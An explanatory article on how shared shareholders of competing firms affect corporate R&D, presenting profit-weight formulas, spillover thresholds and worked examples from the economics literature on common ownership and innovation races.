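# Common ownership, corporate R&amp;D and innovation races

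## How shared shareholders enter a firm's research decision

Common ownership means that the same outside investors hold shares in two or more competing firms. It is now normal among large listed companies in the United States, mainly because savers have moved their money into index funds, which buy every company on a list such as the S&P 500. By early 2018, four asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Fidelity, together managed more than $16 trillion. One of the four was the largest shareholder in 88% of S&P 500 firms (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, *The Common Ownership Hypothesis*, 2019). Economists have argued since the 1980s about how such shareholders affect competition. Research and development (R&D) is a distinct part of that argument because one firm's discoveries can help its rivals as well as hurt them. The same question arises for rival AI developers with investors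 in common.

Suppose a fund owns 20% of firm A and 20% of its competitor, firm B. Firm A is considering a research project that would cost it $10 million more than it could earn back, but B's engineers would learn enough from the results to add $30 million to B's profits. If A considers only its own profits, it drops the project. The fund would prefer that A go ahead, since the fund would lose $2 million on its shares in A and gain $6 million on its shares in B.

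A different project would earn A $10 million but cost B $30 million, because B's customers would leave for A. Looking only at its own profit, A would go ahead, and the fund would end up $4 million worse off. So the fund would like A to do some research it would otherwise reject, and to reject projects like this one. Whether A's managers take the fund's preferences into account is disputed.

### From shareholdings to a profit weight

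Economists express a shared shareholder's influence on a firm as a profit weight, κ (kappa), which is the value the firm places on a dollar of a rival's profit relative to a dollar of its own. A firm with κ = 0 considers only its own profit, while one with κ = 1 values the rival's profit as much as its own, as it would after a full merger.

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, in *Common Ownership in America*, derive κ from two assumptions. One is that investors care about the total profit of their portfolios. Let P be A's profit and Q be B's. An investor i who owns a fraction sᵢ of A and tᵢ of B then wants sᵢP + tᵢQ to be as large as possible. Investors with different portfolios will want different things from A, so the other assumption concerns how A's managers settle the disagreement: they give each investor a control weight wᵢ and maximise the weighted total,

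Σ wᵢ(sᵢP + tᵢQ) = (Σ wᵢsᵢ)P + (Σ wᵢtᵢ)Q.

Dividing by Σ wᵢsᵢ does not change which decision comes out best. It leaves P + κQ, where

κ = Σ wᵢtᵢ / Σ wᵢsᵢ.

Large institutions must disclose their shareholdings, but nobody can look up a control weight. Most researchers therefore assume proportional control, meaning that an investor's influence equals its shareholding (wᵢ = sᵢ). That assumption fits poorly wherever founders or a foundation keep control, as at some AI companies. Under it,

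κ = Σ sᵢtᵢ / Σ sᵢ².

Here is the calculation for two firms with three large shareholders, using holdings from an illustration by Backus and colleagues:

| Shareholder | Share of firm A | Share of firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | 20% | 20% |
| A's founder | 20% | none |
| B's founder | none | 20% |
| Many small investors | 60% | 60% |

Each small investor owns so little that the squares and products of their stakes are negligible. The numerator therefore includes only the fund, and the denominator includes the fund and A's founder, so κ = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04) = 1/2. With the fund holding a fifth of the shares, firm A reverses both decisions. It now values the project that helps B at −10 + ½ × 30 = +$5 million and does it. It values the project that hurts B at 10 − ½ × 30 = −$5 million and drops it.

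Because small investors drop out of the formula, the weight a firm places on a rival's profit can change even when the fund's holdings do not. Suppose A's founder sells their whole stake to thousands of small investors. The weight that A places on B's profit rises from 1/2 to 1, although the fund has bought no shares, while the weight B places on A's profit stays at 1/2. *A Nash in Nash model of corporate control and oligopolistic competition* lists this among the counter-intuitive predictions for which critics attack the standard formula. The effect also appears among S&P 500 firms, where Backus and colleagues attribute between a third and a half of the variation in κ to differences in how concentrated each firm's investors are, and only the rest to overlap between portfolios.

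κ can even exceed 1. If ten investors each own 1% of one firm and 3% of another, and small holders own everything else, the first firm counts a dollar earned by the second as three dollars of its own. Taken literally, its managers should be looking for ways to hand profits over to the other company, a practice known as tunnelling. By 2017 the formula implied such an incentive at over 10% of S&P 500 firms, a prediction that Backus and colleagues themselves find unrealistically strong.

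Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson find that the mean κ across all pairs of S&P 500 firms rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. Many of these pairs are firms that do not compete, and the figures show how managers would act if they weighted shareholders' interests in proportion to their holdings. In a separate article on theory and measurement, they report that giving large investors more or less than proportional influence hardly changes the 2017 average but does affect how often κ exceeds 1. They add that researchers cannot simply estimate these control weights from market data because an industry may have a handful of firms and several thousand investors.

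In cross-ownership, a firm itself holds shares in its rival. The term "overlapping ownership" covers both this and common ownership. Vives (2019), in *Common ownership, market power, and innovation*, shows that a stake of a given size produces a different κ depending on who holds it and with what rights. In a market of two firms, κ is 0.2 if each firm owns 20% of the other without voting rights. If instead two investors each own 80% of one firm and 20% of the other, and have no say in the firm where they hold the minority stake, κ is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the minority stakes carry votes in proportion to their size, κ rises to about 0.47, because each firm's decisions then partly reflect the interests of an investor whose stake in the rival is four times as large.

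### What a separately owned firm leaves out

The project that taught B's engineers something created a technology spillover, which occurs when one firm's research benefits another firm that doesn't pay for it. Economists write β for the share of a firm's research effort that spills over. The project that drew away B's customers involved business stealing, the part of an innovator's gain that comes from taking customers and profits from rivals. Business stealing grows with product similarity, written a, which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones.

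When A and B have separate owners, A ignores the $30 million that B gains from one kind of research or loses from the other. Compared with what would maximize the two firms' joint profits, A does too little research that spills over to B and too much that takes B's customers. Joint profits also differ from the benefit to society, because they exclude what customers gain when they switch to a better or cheaper product. An owner who stops A from taking B's customers may well harm those customers.

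The balance between the two effects varies widely across pairs of firms. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation*, give the example of IBM, which patents in much the same fields as Intel, Motorola and Apple. On a scale where 1 means an identical spread of patents across technology classes, IBM scores 0.76 with Intel, 0.46 with Motorola and 0.64 with Apple, against an average of 0.038 for all pairs of firms in the sample. On the equivalent scale for the markets in which they sell, IBM scores 0.65 with Apple but only 0.01 with Intel and Motorola. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street were among the top owners of all four companies in 2015. These three shareholders would have gained on both holdings from an IBM discovery that Intel could use, but much less from one that won customers from Apple, because their Apple shares would have lost value.

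The same contrast between patents and sales makes it possible to estimate how large the effects are. In the older benchmark, *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) studied how listed US firms were affected when their neighbours in technology or in the product market did more research. Because research spending and success can rise together for other reasons, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives for R&D to estimate the causal effect. Technology spillovers outweighed the effects of product market rivalry, and the gross return to society from an extra dollar of R&D was at least twice the return to the firm that spent it.

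Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the earlier study with data up to 2015 and 1,985 firms instead of 705. They estimated a social return to R&D of 57.7% and a private return of 13.6%, a ratio of about four to one. The earlier estimates were 55.0% and 20.7%.

The way the two returns are calculated matters for common ownership. Both start from the effect of a firm's R&D on its own productivity, which is small, with a 1% larger stock of R&D going with 0.015% more output. The social return adds the effect on technologically close firms, 0.231. The private return adds the output that the firm takes from its rivals, 0.043, a figure that assumes half of a rival's loss in market value comes from lower output and half from lower prices. Each sum is then multiplied by 2.345, the median ratio of output to R&D stock. By this arithmetic,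 nearly three-quarters of a firm's private return to research is business stealing, and over nine-tenths of the social return goes to other firms.

These rough calculations treat all firms as equal in sales, R&D and links to one another. They also count any knowledge that reaches another firm as a spillover, although some of it is transferred under contract. When Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022), in *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, added data on voluntary technology transfers between listed firms, the gap between social and private returns narrowed. That weakens the case for shared owners as a remedy, because a licence fee already pays A for part of B's benefit.

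A gap would remain, and a positive κ would make A take some of it into account. But κ applies to every change in B's profits, so A would also count the loss to B from the customers A takes. Total research therefore rises only where β is large enough relative to a.

### Whether managers weigh rivals' profits

This all assumes that managers behave as κ implies. The best-known evidence is about prices. Early studies linked common ownership to weaker competition among airlines and banks. Other economists contested those results, and Backus and colleagues consider the early statistical methods unreliable in many settings.

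One difficulty is that shareholders do not run companies. A chief executive may not know what else the firm's investors own, and the people who set prices or choose research projects work several levels below. At a 2018 US Federal Trade Commission hearing, Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, doubted that an anticompetitive signal in top managers' pay could get through such a complex organisation.

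In *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2023) propose a mechanism in which owners don't have to tell the firm to compete less. In their model, a firm's main owner chooses how strongly the top manager's pay depends on the firm's profit. Stronger incentives make the manager work harder at cutting costs. Lower costs lead the firm's pricing staff, who know nothing about the owners, to charge less, and the lower prices take profit from rivals. An owner with shares in those rivals therefore has a reason to set weaker incentives than an undiversified owner would.

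They find the pattern in pay data. A chief executive's wealth is 10.5% less sensitive to the firm's performance at the 75th percentile of common ownership than at the 25th. A third factor could affect both ownership and pay, so they also look at firms already in the S&P 500 when a competitor joined the index. Index funds then buy more of the competitor, which raises κ at the incumbent firm without changing who owns the incumbent. Over the following years, the pay of the incumbent's top manager became less sensitive to performance.

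This is the best evidence that κ can work through passive owners, but it applies only partly to research. Cutting costs is what economists call process innovation, and the paper takes its cost equation from standard models of it. In the paper's model, however, a manager's effort benefits only the manager's own firm. With large spillovers, the same logic would imply stronger incentives. A pay contract also changes how hard the manager works on everything, whereas the fund in the example wanted one project done and the other dropped.

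Shareholders who want to choose between a firm's projects have to make their views known, and some do. *Interventions by Common Owners* (Shekita, 2021) collects 30 publicly documented cases in which common owners used private meetings, public statements, votes or pay to influence companies. In the case closest to research, during the COVID-19 pandemic, investors openly pressed pharmaceutical firms to collaborate with rivals and stop enforcing patents, which would increase spillovers between companies those investors owned.

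In 2017 the Vision Fund of the Japanese investment company SoftBank bought 15% of Uber and put two people on its board. SoftBank was also the largest shareholder of Grab, Uber's competitor in Southeast Asia. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, wanted its ride-hailing companies to stop wasting money on fighting one another. In March 2018 Uber sold its business in the region to Grab in return for 27.5% of Grab's shares, so the two companies were linked by cross-ownership as well as common ownership.

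Shekita suspects that most interventions never become public, which is plausible but cannot be checked. The thirty cases were chosen because an owner intervened, so they show that intervention happens but not how often, and few of them concern research.

Sceptics focus mainly on index funds. Few dispute that these funds have votes. Fox and Patel (2022), in *Common Ownership*, note that the three largest fund managers together hold about 21% of a typical S&P 500 firm. In the first half of 2017, small shareholders voted only 29% of their shares, while institutions voted 91%. But shareholders vote on directors, pay and mergers, not on which molecule to test or which chip to design.

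The fund manager's motive to intervene is the weaker part of the argument. Gains on a fund's shares belong to its clients, while the manager earns a fee. If that fee is 0.1% of assets a year, the $4 million that A's first project would add to the portfolio brings the manager $4,000 a year, from which it would have to pay someone to learn about the project and argue for it. BlackRock recorded 2,050 engagements with 1,458 companies in 2019, about 1.4 per company, which leaves little opportunity to discuss the details of a research programme.

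The legal scholars Hemphill and Kahan, who consider the case for broad reform unproven, discuss an easier method they call selective omission. An investor presses for changes that would help its whole portfolio and stays silent about changes that would help one firm at another's expense. Staying silent takes no effort and leaves no evidence for researchers to find. Selective omission also distinguishes between projects, which a flat pay contract does not.

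How strong the objection is depends on the owner. Tzanaki, a competition lawyer, separates "concentrated" from "diffuse" common ownership for this reason, and associates passive influence with the diffuse kind. An index manager with a few per cent of every company in the market has little to gain from any one laboratory. SoftBank, by contrast, had large stakes in two rivals and seats on Uber's board, and its founder was willing to fly to Jakarta to discuss the next merger.

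## When shared ownership raises or lowers research spending

If managers give weight κ to rivals' profits, they have a reason to do more research, because their discoveries can lower rivals' costs. They also have a reason to do less, because they hold back sales to protect rivals' prices, and a firm that sells less gains less from cutting its own costs. Antón and colleagues, in *Innovation*, compare the two effects in a model of process innovation that builds on d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's 1988 model. In the simplest version, with n identical firms, research rises with κ if and only if the spillover β exceeds a/(2 + a(n − 1)), where a is product similarity.

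### Demand, costs and the firm's two decisions

Each firm makes one product. It chooses how much to produce, q, and how much research to do, x. Firm i can charge a price of

pᵢ = A − qᵢ − a × (rivals' total output).

A is the price at which nobody would buy even the first unit. Each extra unit a firm sells lowers its own price by $1 and every rival's price by $a. With a = 0.8, a firm that expands lowers its rivals' prices nearly as much as its own.

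Research lowers the cost of making each unit:

cᵢ = c − xᵢ − β × (rivals' total research).

Here c is the unit cost without any research, and x is the number of dollars that a firm's own research takes off it. If β = 0.5, a firm that cuts its own unit cost by $4 also cuts each rival's by $2, and receives nothing in return. The firm pays γxᵢ²/2 for its research, so doubling the saving takes four times the money, and a larger γ (gamma) means more expensive research. Its profit is its margin times its output, less the research bill. Its managers maximise

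own profit + κ × (rivals' total profit).

Take output first. Selling one more unit earns the firm a margin of pᵢ − cᵢ. It also takes $1 off the price of the qᵢ units the firm already sells, and $a off the price of everything its rivals sell, a loss that the firm counts at weight κ. The firm expands until the gain equals the losses:

pᵢ − cᵢ = qᵢ + κa × (rivals' total output).

An extra dollar of cost reduction saves $1 on every unit the firm makes and $β on every unit its rivals make, and again the firm counts the rivals' savings at weight κ. It does research until the last dollar of cost reduction costs as much as it is worth:

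γxᵢ = qᵢ + κβ × (rivals' total output).

κ appears in both of these first-order conditions. In the output condition it makes the firm hold out for a wider margin, which the firm gets by producing less. In the research condition it adds the rivals' savings to the reward for research. But that reward also includes the firm's own output, which has fallen. Business stealing affects research only by this route: a firm that no longer wants to take its rivals' customers has fewer units over which to spread a discovery.

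### Deriving the threshold

Identical firms make identical choices, so a firm's rivals together produce (n − 1)q and do (n − 1)x of research. Putting this and the formulas for price and cost into the two conditions gives

Dq = (A − c) + Bx and γx = Tq,

where

D = 2 + a(n − 1)(1 + κ), B = 1 + β(n − 1), T = 1 + κβ(n − 1).

D grows as firms hold back more output. T is the value that a firm puts on a cost reduction, compared with a firm that counts only its own savings. B is the total cost saving that each firm enjoys when all of them do one unit of research. Replacing q with γx/T and solving for x gives

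x = (A − c) / (γD/T − B).

Only D and T contain κ, so research rises with κ when T grows by a larger percentage than D. Compared with separate ownership, a weight of κ raises T by the fraction κβ(n − 1) and D by the fraction κa(n − 1)/(2 + a(n − 1)). Dividing both by κ(n − 1) leaves the condition

β > a / (2 + a(n − 1)).

κ cancels because it multiplies both effects. If a little common ownership raises research, more of it raises research further, all the way to a full merger. The weight matters only for the size of the change. The cost of research and the strength of demand drop out of the condition as well.

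The threshold falls as the number of firms rises. Each additional rival also benefits from a firm's discoveries, so the increase in T grows as fast as the number of rivals. The percentage increase in D levels off and never reaches κ, because D already includes the pressure that rivals' output puts on prices, and that pressure also grows with their number. At a = 0.8, the threshold is 0.29 for two firms, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten. The threshold is highest, at one third, when there are two firms selling identical products.

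*Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2017) uses estimates by Bloom and colleagues to put the average spillover at 0.4 to 0.5, with large differences between industries. At that level, common ownership would raise research in the average industry, regardless of how few firms there are or how similar their products are. But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of a linear demand curve, and more research does not by itself make customers better off.

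The threshold exists only because firms apply the same κ when they choose output. If they took one another's profits into account only when choosing research, D would not change, and any positive spillover would raise research. López and Vives contrast their results with an earlier model of this kind by Leahy and Neary, in which firms cooperate only on research, and both research and output rise whenever there are spillovers. However, a shareholder in two rivals has no obvious reason to want them to cooperate on research but compete fully on output.

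### A worked example

With three firms, a = 0.8, γ = 10 and A − c = $100, the threshold is 0.8/3.6, or 0.222. The table compares separate ownership with shared ownership at κ = 0.5, for one spillover below the threshold and one above it.

| Per firm | β = 0.1, κ = 0 | β = 0.1, κ = 0.5 | β = 0.5, κ = 0 | β = 0.5, κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own research, x (dollars off unit cost) | 2.87 | 2.58 | 2.94 | 3.66 |
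| Research spending ($) | 41.3 | 33.2 | 43.3 | 66.9 |
| Total fall in unit cost, with rivals' spillovers ($) | 3.45 | 3.09 | 5.88 | 7.32 |
| Output (units) | 28.7 | 23.4 | 29.4 | 24.4 |

Raising κ to 0.5 increases D by 22% at both spillover levels. When β is 0.1, T rises by only 10%, so each firm does about a tenth less research. When β is 0.5, T rises by 50%, so each firm does about a quarter more.

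A firm's research spending is a poor guide to how much knowledge it gains. With separate owners, a firm in the high-spillover industry spends $43.3 on research and a firm in the low-spillover industry spends $41.3. But unit cost falls by $5.88 in the first industry and by only $3.45 in the second, because firms in the first get half of everything their two rivals discover. Changes in spending also overstate changes in research, because spending grows with the square of x. At β = 0.5, common ownership raises research by 24% and spending by 55%.

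Output falls at both spillover levels. Even where research increases, the price rises by about $13 while unit cost falls by $1.43.

### Three regions

López and Vives (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2019) model firms that sell identical products but allow for a wider range of demand and cost curves. They find up to three regions. At low spillovers, more common ownership reduces both research and output. At intermediate spillovers, research rises and output falls, as in the right half of the table. At high spillovers, both rise. Research never falls while output rises, because less research means higher costs, and κ already weakens the firms' incentive to sell.

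For straight-line demand, their boundary between the low and intermediate regions is 1/(n + 1), which is the earlier threshold with a = 1. The boundary of the high region is much harder to reach. In the linear model of Antón and colleagues, output rises with κ only if

β(1 + β(n − 1)) > aγ.

The cost of research matters because production costs have to fall by enough to outweigh the firms' restraint. In the worked example, aγ is 8 and the left-hand side cannot exceed 3, even if every discovery spills over completely, so the high region does not exist. If γ were 3 instead of 10, the high region would begin at a spillover of 0.87. Vives points out that in this region margins can widen while prices fall, since production costs fall by more.

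κ dropped out of the research threshold because each extra unit of output lowered the price by the same amount. Many demand curves flatten as output grows. With such convex demand, firms pass on more of any cost reduction to their customers, and López and Vives explain that this gives them less reason to seek one. The threshold then rises with κ. One of their examples has eight firms and a demand curve on which a 1% price rise always loses about 1.25% of sales. The formula they give for this case puts the threshold at 0.14 when κ is 0 and at 0.21 when κ is 0.2. Beyond a κ of about 0.49, well below the 2017 average for pairs of S&P 500 firms, it exceeds 1, the largest possible spillover, so any further common ownership reduces research. If demand curves the other way, the threshold falls as κ rises.

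When firms set prices instead of quantities, Antón and colleagues find that the direction still depends on how large β is relative to a, but the thresholds change. For three firms with a = 0.8, the β above which a first small amount of common ownership raises research drops from 0.22 to 0.04. Price competition between similar products leaves thin margins, and a small κ does not widen them much. The threshold rises to 0.15 at κ = 0.5, and close to a full merger no spillover is large enough for common ownership to raise research. So with price competition, too, a moderate overlap in ownership can raise research where a nearly complete one would lower it.

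### Who gains

López and Vives prove that profits rise with κ in all three regions. Investors therefore gain from greater overlap whether research spending rises or falls, provided they can commit to maintaining that overlap. This also means that higher profits are not evidence that common ownership has encouraged innovation.

Customers care about the price, which depends on output, so they lose in the low and intermediate regions and gain only in the high one. They lose whenever research falls and may lose even when it rises.

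Total surplus is profits plus consumer surplus, the difference between what customers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. It falls with κ in the low region and rises in the high region. In the intermediate region, raising κ has two opposing effects. It partly corrects the underinvestment in research that occurs because firms ignore its value to rivals, but it further reduces output, which is already too low because firms have market power. As κ approaches 1, hardly any of the spillover is left to correct, but the restriction of output keeps growing. The best κ for society is therefore often somewhere between separate ownership and a full merger.

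In the worked example with β = 0.5, raising κ from 0 to 0.5 increases each firm's research by a quarter and its profit from $822 to $1,004. Consumer surplus falls from $3,374 to $2,320, and total surplus falls by 9%, from $5,839 to $5,332.

López and Vives give formulas for the spillover levels at which common ownership starts to help. The table below applies them to identical products and linear demand, using their cost and demand figures for an industry of six firms.

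| Number of firms | Research rises if β exceeds | Total surplus can rise if β exceeds | Consumers can gain if β exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | never | never |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.77 | never |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.70 |

The research and total surplus columns differ widely. With three firms and a spillover of 0.5, common ownership would increase research but reduce total surplus at every κ. With six firms, the κ that maximizes total surplus is 0.13 at the same spillover and 0.72 at a spillover of 0.8.

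In the six-firm industry, the best κ for consumers is 0 for spillovers up to 0.91 and 1 above that. No value in between is ever best for them in this model, because whether raising κ increases output also doesn't depend on the level of κ. If a little common ownership raises output, a full merger raises it most. The jump from 0 to 1 comes from the linear model. With the demand curve from the eight-firm example, a full merger is never optimal.

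Concentration matters so much because each firm in a crowded industry can benefit from the discoveries of many others, which leaves more underinvestment for shared owners to correct. By these figures, shared ownership cannot improve outcomes in an industry of two or three firms at the average spillover of 0.4 to 0.5. Cheaper research would lower the thresholds for total surplus and consumers. But in a variant where rivals benefit from a firm's spending rather than its cost savings, the consumers' threshold is the same for any number of firms.

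López and Vives conclude that antitrust authorities should examine overlapping ownership most closely in concentrated industries and in those with low spillovers, for example because of strong patents. They also see a tension in current policy, because authorities say they protect consumers but tolerate a great deal of shared ownership and joint research. Product similarity is a less reliable guide than concentration. When firms set prices, Vives finds that the socially best κ is highest for products that are either unrelated or almost identical, and lowest for those in between.

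### When rivals can see the research

In the model so far, firms choose research and output at the same time, so no firm can observe a rival's research and respond to it. López and Vives also solve a two-stage version, in which firms first commit to an amount of research that their rivals can see and then compete for customers.

A firm now has to consider how its research will change its rivals' output. Lower costs let the firm sell more, which pushes rivals to cut back, but spillovers also lower the rivals' costs, which encourages them to expand. With identical products and linear demand, rivals cut back if β is below (1 + κ)/2 and expand if it is above. For separately owned firms, this threshold is 0.5. When β is below 0.5, these firms do more research than they would if rivals couldn't see it, because it gains them market share, and when β is above 0.5 they do less, because it makes their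 rivals more competitive. With two separately owned firms, the reward for a given cost reduction is a third larger than in the one-stage model if nothing spills over, and a third smaller if everything does.

Common ownership also affects the incentive to do research by changing how rivals respond to a cost cut. A rival that counts part of a firm's profits as its own will give up more sales when that firm becomes the cheaper producer. With two firms and no spillovers, a $1 cut in one firm's unit cost leads the other to reduce its output by 0.33 units when κ, the weight each firm puts on the other's profits, is 0, and by 0.86 units when κ is 0.5. Common ownership therefore makes research a better way of winning customers, but it also makes the firm less keen to take them from its rival.

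Firms' greater willingness to cut output when a rival does more research can outweigh the other effects of common ownership. Suppose there are two firms with identical products and no spillovers, and γ = 10 and A − c = $100 as before. If neither firm can see the other's research, raising κ from 0 to 0.5 reduces research per firm from 3.45 to 2.94, as the threshold predicts. If they can, research rises from 4.65 to 4.93. López and Vives's formula for the linear case implies that, starting from separate ownership, a small increase in κ raises research that rivals can see, at every spillover level and for any number of firms. Output and total surplus still fall in the two-firm example because the firms are already spending heavily to take sales from each other, so the extra research is not an argument for common ownership.

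At high spillovers, visibility strengthens the case for common ownership. It makes separately owned firms even more reluctant to do research that helps their rivals, so there is more underinvestment to correct, and the best κ for society is higher than in the one-stage model. López and Vives also find cases where the best κ for consumers is higher than the best κ for society as a whole. In one, with six firms and a spillover of 0.65, consumer surplus falls and then rises as κ increases, and is highest under a full merger. Total surplus peaks at a lower κ, because beyond that point the extra research costs more than the resulting cost reductions are worth.

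If firms compete on price, letting rivals see a firm's research discourages that research at almost any level of spillover. A firm with lower costs charges less, and its rivals respond by cutting their prices. Each firm expects this response when it decides how much research to do.

The two-stage results deserve more weight if research works as a public commitment, but Vives describes the evidence for this as scant. Research spending usually comes before sales, but competitors often cannot observe how much effort a firm is making or what it has promised its managers for success. The one-stage model is the better default for research that stays inside the firm. Where companies announce large programmes that they cannot easily reverse, the simple threshold may give the wrong sign when spillovers are low.

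### What the model leaves out

The threshold formula treats all firms alike. The general version of the model lets product similarity, spillovers and κ differ between pairs of firms, but Antón and colleagues still assume that knowledge flows equally in both directions within a pair, because the available measures don't distinguish between the directions. If a leading firm's research helps a follower but the follower's research doesn't help the leader, κ gives only the leader a reason to do more research.

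The number of firms also stays the same whatever κ is. *Free entry* (2024), an article on overlapping ownership and market entry, cites recent empirical work suggesting that such ownership contributes to the decline in new firms entering US markets. If so, κ affects the threshold by changing n. In the worked example, losing one of the three firms would raise the threshold from 0.22 to 0.29. In an industry with a spillover of 0.25, common ownership would then discourage research instead of encouraging it.

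A larger omission is the choice of what to research. Antón and colleagues say that they study only the intensity of innovation and that common ownership may also influence which projects firms pursue. In the model, each firm has one kind of research, with a given β, and can only do more or less of it. Shared owners who could influence the choice of projects might greatly change what firms research without changing total spending.

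In the model, all firms also finish their research at the same time and all of them use the results, so no firm can win a patent or gain from being faster. A firm that spends γx²/2 on research is certain to get its cost reduction of x, so the model leaves out the benefit of having several firms attempt the same thing in case one of them fails.

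## Research that may fail: new products and the number of firms that try

A company that looks for a new drug may not find one, which leaves it with nothing to sell. Economists call this kind of research product innovation. The model in the previous section assumed that cost-cutting research always succeeds, so it could not show how shared owners affect the chance that a product exists or the number of firms that sell it. Stenbacka and Van Moer (2022), in *Overlapping Ownership and Product Innovation*, study both in a model of two firms that each invest in research that may produce a new product. They find that shared ownership can increase research even without technology spillovers, but can also lead one firm to stop trying.

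### What a second success is worth

Firm A spends x on research and succeeds with probability f(x). More spending raises the probability, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Firm B faces the same odds. A firm that succeeds alone earns the monopoly profit M. If both succeed, each earns φM, where φ (phi) is a fraction that depends on how hard they compete. Writing f_A and f_B for the two probabilities, there are four outcomes:

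| Outcome | Probability | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | (1 − f_A)(1 − f_B) | 0 | 0 |
| Only A succeeds | f_A(1 − f_B) | M | 0 |
| Only B succeeds | (1 − f_A)f_B | 0 | M |
| Both succeed | f_A f_B | φM | φM |

Each firm also pays for its research, whether or not it succeeds. Stenbacka and Van Moer assume that a firm maximizes (1 − α) times its own profit plus α times its rival's, with α between 0 and 1/2. Dividing by 1 − α turns this into own profit plus κ times the rival's profit, with κ = α/(1 − α). For example, κ is 0.25 when α is 0.2, and 1 when α is 1/2.

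What A's success is worth depends on whether B succeeds too. If B fails, A's success brings in M. If B succeeds, A gains only φM, and B, which would otherwise have had the market to itself, loses (1 − φ)M. A counts that loss at weight κ, so its success is worth φM − κ(1 − φ)M. This equals M(1 − R), where

R = (1 + κ)(1 − φ) = (1 − φ)/(1 − α).

R is the fraction of the monopoly profit that A's success loses in value when B succeeds as well. A keeps spending until the last dollar brings in a dollar, which gives the first-order condition

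f′(x) × M × (1 − R f_B) = 1,

where f′(x) is the increase in A's chance of success from one more dollar.

Ownership enters this condition only through R. As κ rises, research moves in the opposite direction to R, provided both firms stay in the contest and do the same amount of research. κ has two opposing effects on R. The business-eroding effect works through the factor 1 + κ, which raises R and reduces research because a firm with shared owners is reluctant to erode its rival's monopoly. The competition-softening effect works through φ. Two sellers with shared owners compete less fiercely and earn more, so 1 − φ shrinks, which lowers R and increases research.

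Suppose φ is 0.4 under separate ownership, so R is 0.6. If α rises to 0.2 and φ stays at 0.4, R rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and research drops. If φ also rises to 0.55, R falls to 0.45/0.8 = 0.5625 and research rises. Research stays the same if φ rises to 0.52.

For example, suppose M is $100 million and each extra $1 million of research removes about 3% of a firm's remaining chance of failure. Economists call this a constant hazard rate.

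| | κ = 0, φ = 0.4 | κ = 0.25, φ = 0.4 | κ = 0.25, φ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Research per firm ($ million) | 24.2 | 21.8 | 24.9 |
| Each firm's chance of success | 52% | 48% | 53% |
| Chance of no seller | 23% | 27% | 22% |
| Chance of one seller | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of two sellers | 27% | 23% | 28% |

The change in research shifts the chance that customers get no product by several percentage points, and the chance of competition by about as much in the opposite direction.

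### How far competition has to soften

A φ of 0.55 means two sellers together earn 110% of what a monopolist would. That is possible only if their products differ enough for the second one to add to total profit. With identical products, two sellers can't jointly earn more than M, so φ can't exceed 1/2.

Stenbacka and Van Moer calculate φ for two standard kinds of competition. In the first, the firms sell identical products, choose quantities and face linear demand. φ then rises from 4/9 under separate ownership to 1/2 as κ approaches 1. R rises throughout, from 0.56 to 1, so any shared ownership reduces research, and a merger reduces it most.

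The other case is Hotelling's model, in which customers are spread evenly along a line between two sellers and dislike products far from their own taste. Imagine a million customers who would each pay $100 for a product that suited them perfectly and $70 for one at the far end of the line. A single seller charges $70 and sells to everyone. Two sellers charge $30/(1 − κ), up to a ceiling of $85, the most that a customer halfway between them would pay. With research as productive as before, the results are:

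| | κ = 0 | κ = 0.35 | κ = 0.65 | κ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price with two sellers | $30 | $46 | $85 | $85 |
| R | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Each firm's chance of success | 34.6% | 32.5% | 37.3% | 34.6% |
| Expected consumer surplus ($ million) | 14.3 | 11.5 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| Expected total surplus ($ million) | 21.2 | 20.9 | 21.5 | 21.2 |

As κ rises, research falls, then rises, then falls again. At first a higher κ barely raises the price, so the business-eroding effect dominates. The price then climbs faster and faster, and from a κ of about 0.35 the competition-softening effect is larger. Once the price reaches its ceiling at a κ of 0.65, competition cannot soften any further and research falls again. In both kinds of competition, then, a little shared ownership raises prices and reduces research.

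A full merger leads to the same amount of research as separate ownership. A separately owned firm that succeeds second earns $15 million by selling to half the customers at $30 each. A merged firm that already has one product also gains $15 million from a second, because it can raise the price for all customers from $70 to $85. Partial ownership is therefore not a midpoint between separation and merger in its effect on research.

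The gain in total surplus at a κ of 0.65 is small, about 1%, and customers don't share in it. Every customer buys one unit whatever the price, so a higher price only moves money from customers to firms. Expected consumer surplus is over 40% lower than under separate ownership.

In the published version of the model, *Overlapping ownership and product innovation* (2023), customers can gain from shared ownership, particularly when projects are complex. They also gain in the example if research is half as productive. Moving from separate ownership to a κ of 0.65 then raises each firm's chance of success from 2.7% to 2.9% and expected consumer surplus by about 3%. Both firms succeed so rarely that customers hardly ever pay the higher two-seller price, and they benefit much more often from the better chance of getting any product.

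### When one firm stops

If R exceeds 1, a second success has negative value. Suppose the products are closer substitutes, so that customers would pay $85 instead of $70 for the one at the far end of the line. A single seller would then earn $85 million, while two sellers would earn $9.4 million each at a κ of 0.2. If A has succeeded, B's success would bring B $9.4 million and cost A $75.6 million. B gives A's loss a weight of 0.2, so it counts that loss as $15.1 million and would rather fail.

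R exceeds 1 when φ is less than α, or equivalently when φ is less than κ/(1 + κ). Stenbacka and Van Moer show that, with a constant hazard rate, the equilibrium with two active firms breaks down exactly when R exceeds 1. Each firm does less research when its rival does more, and in this case it overreacts. A small lead for A makes B cut back, A responds by spending more, and the gap widens until B spends nothing.

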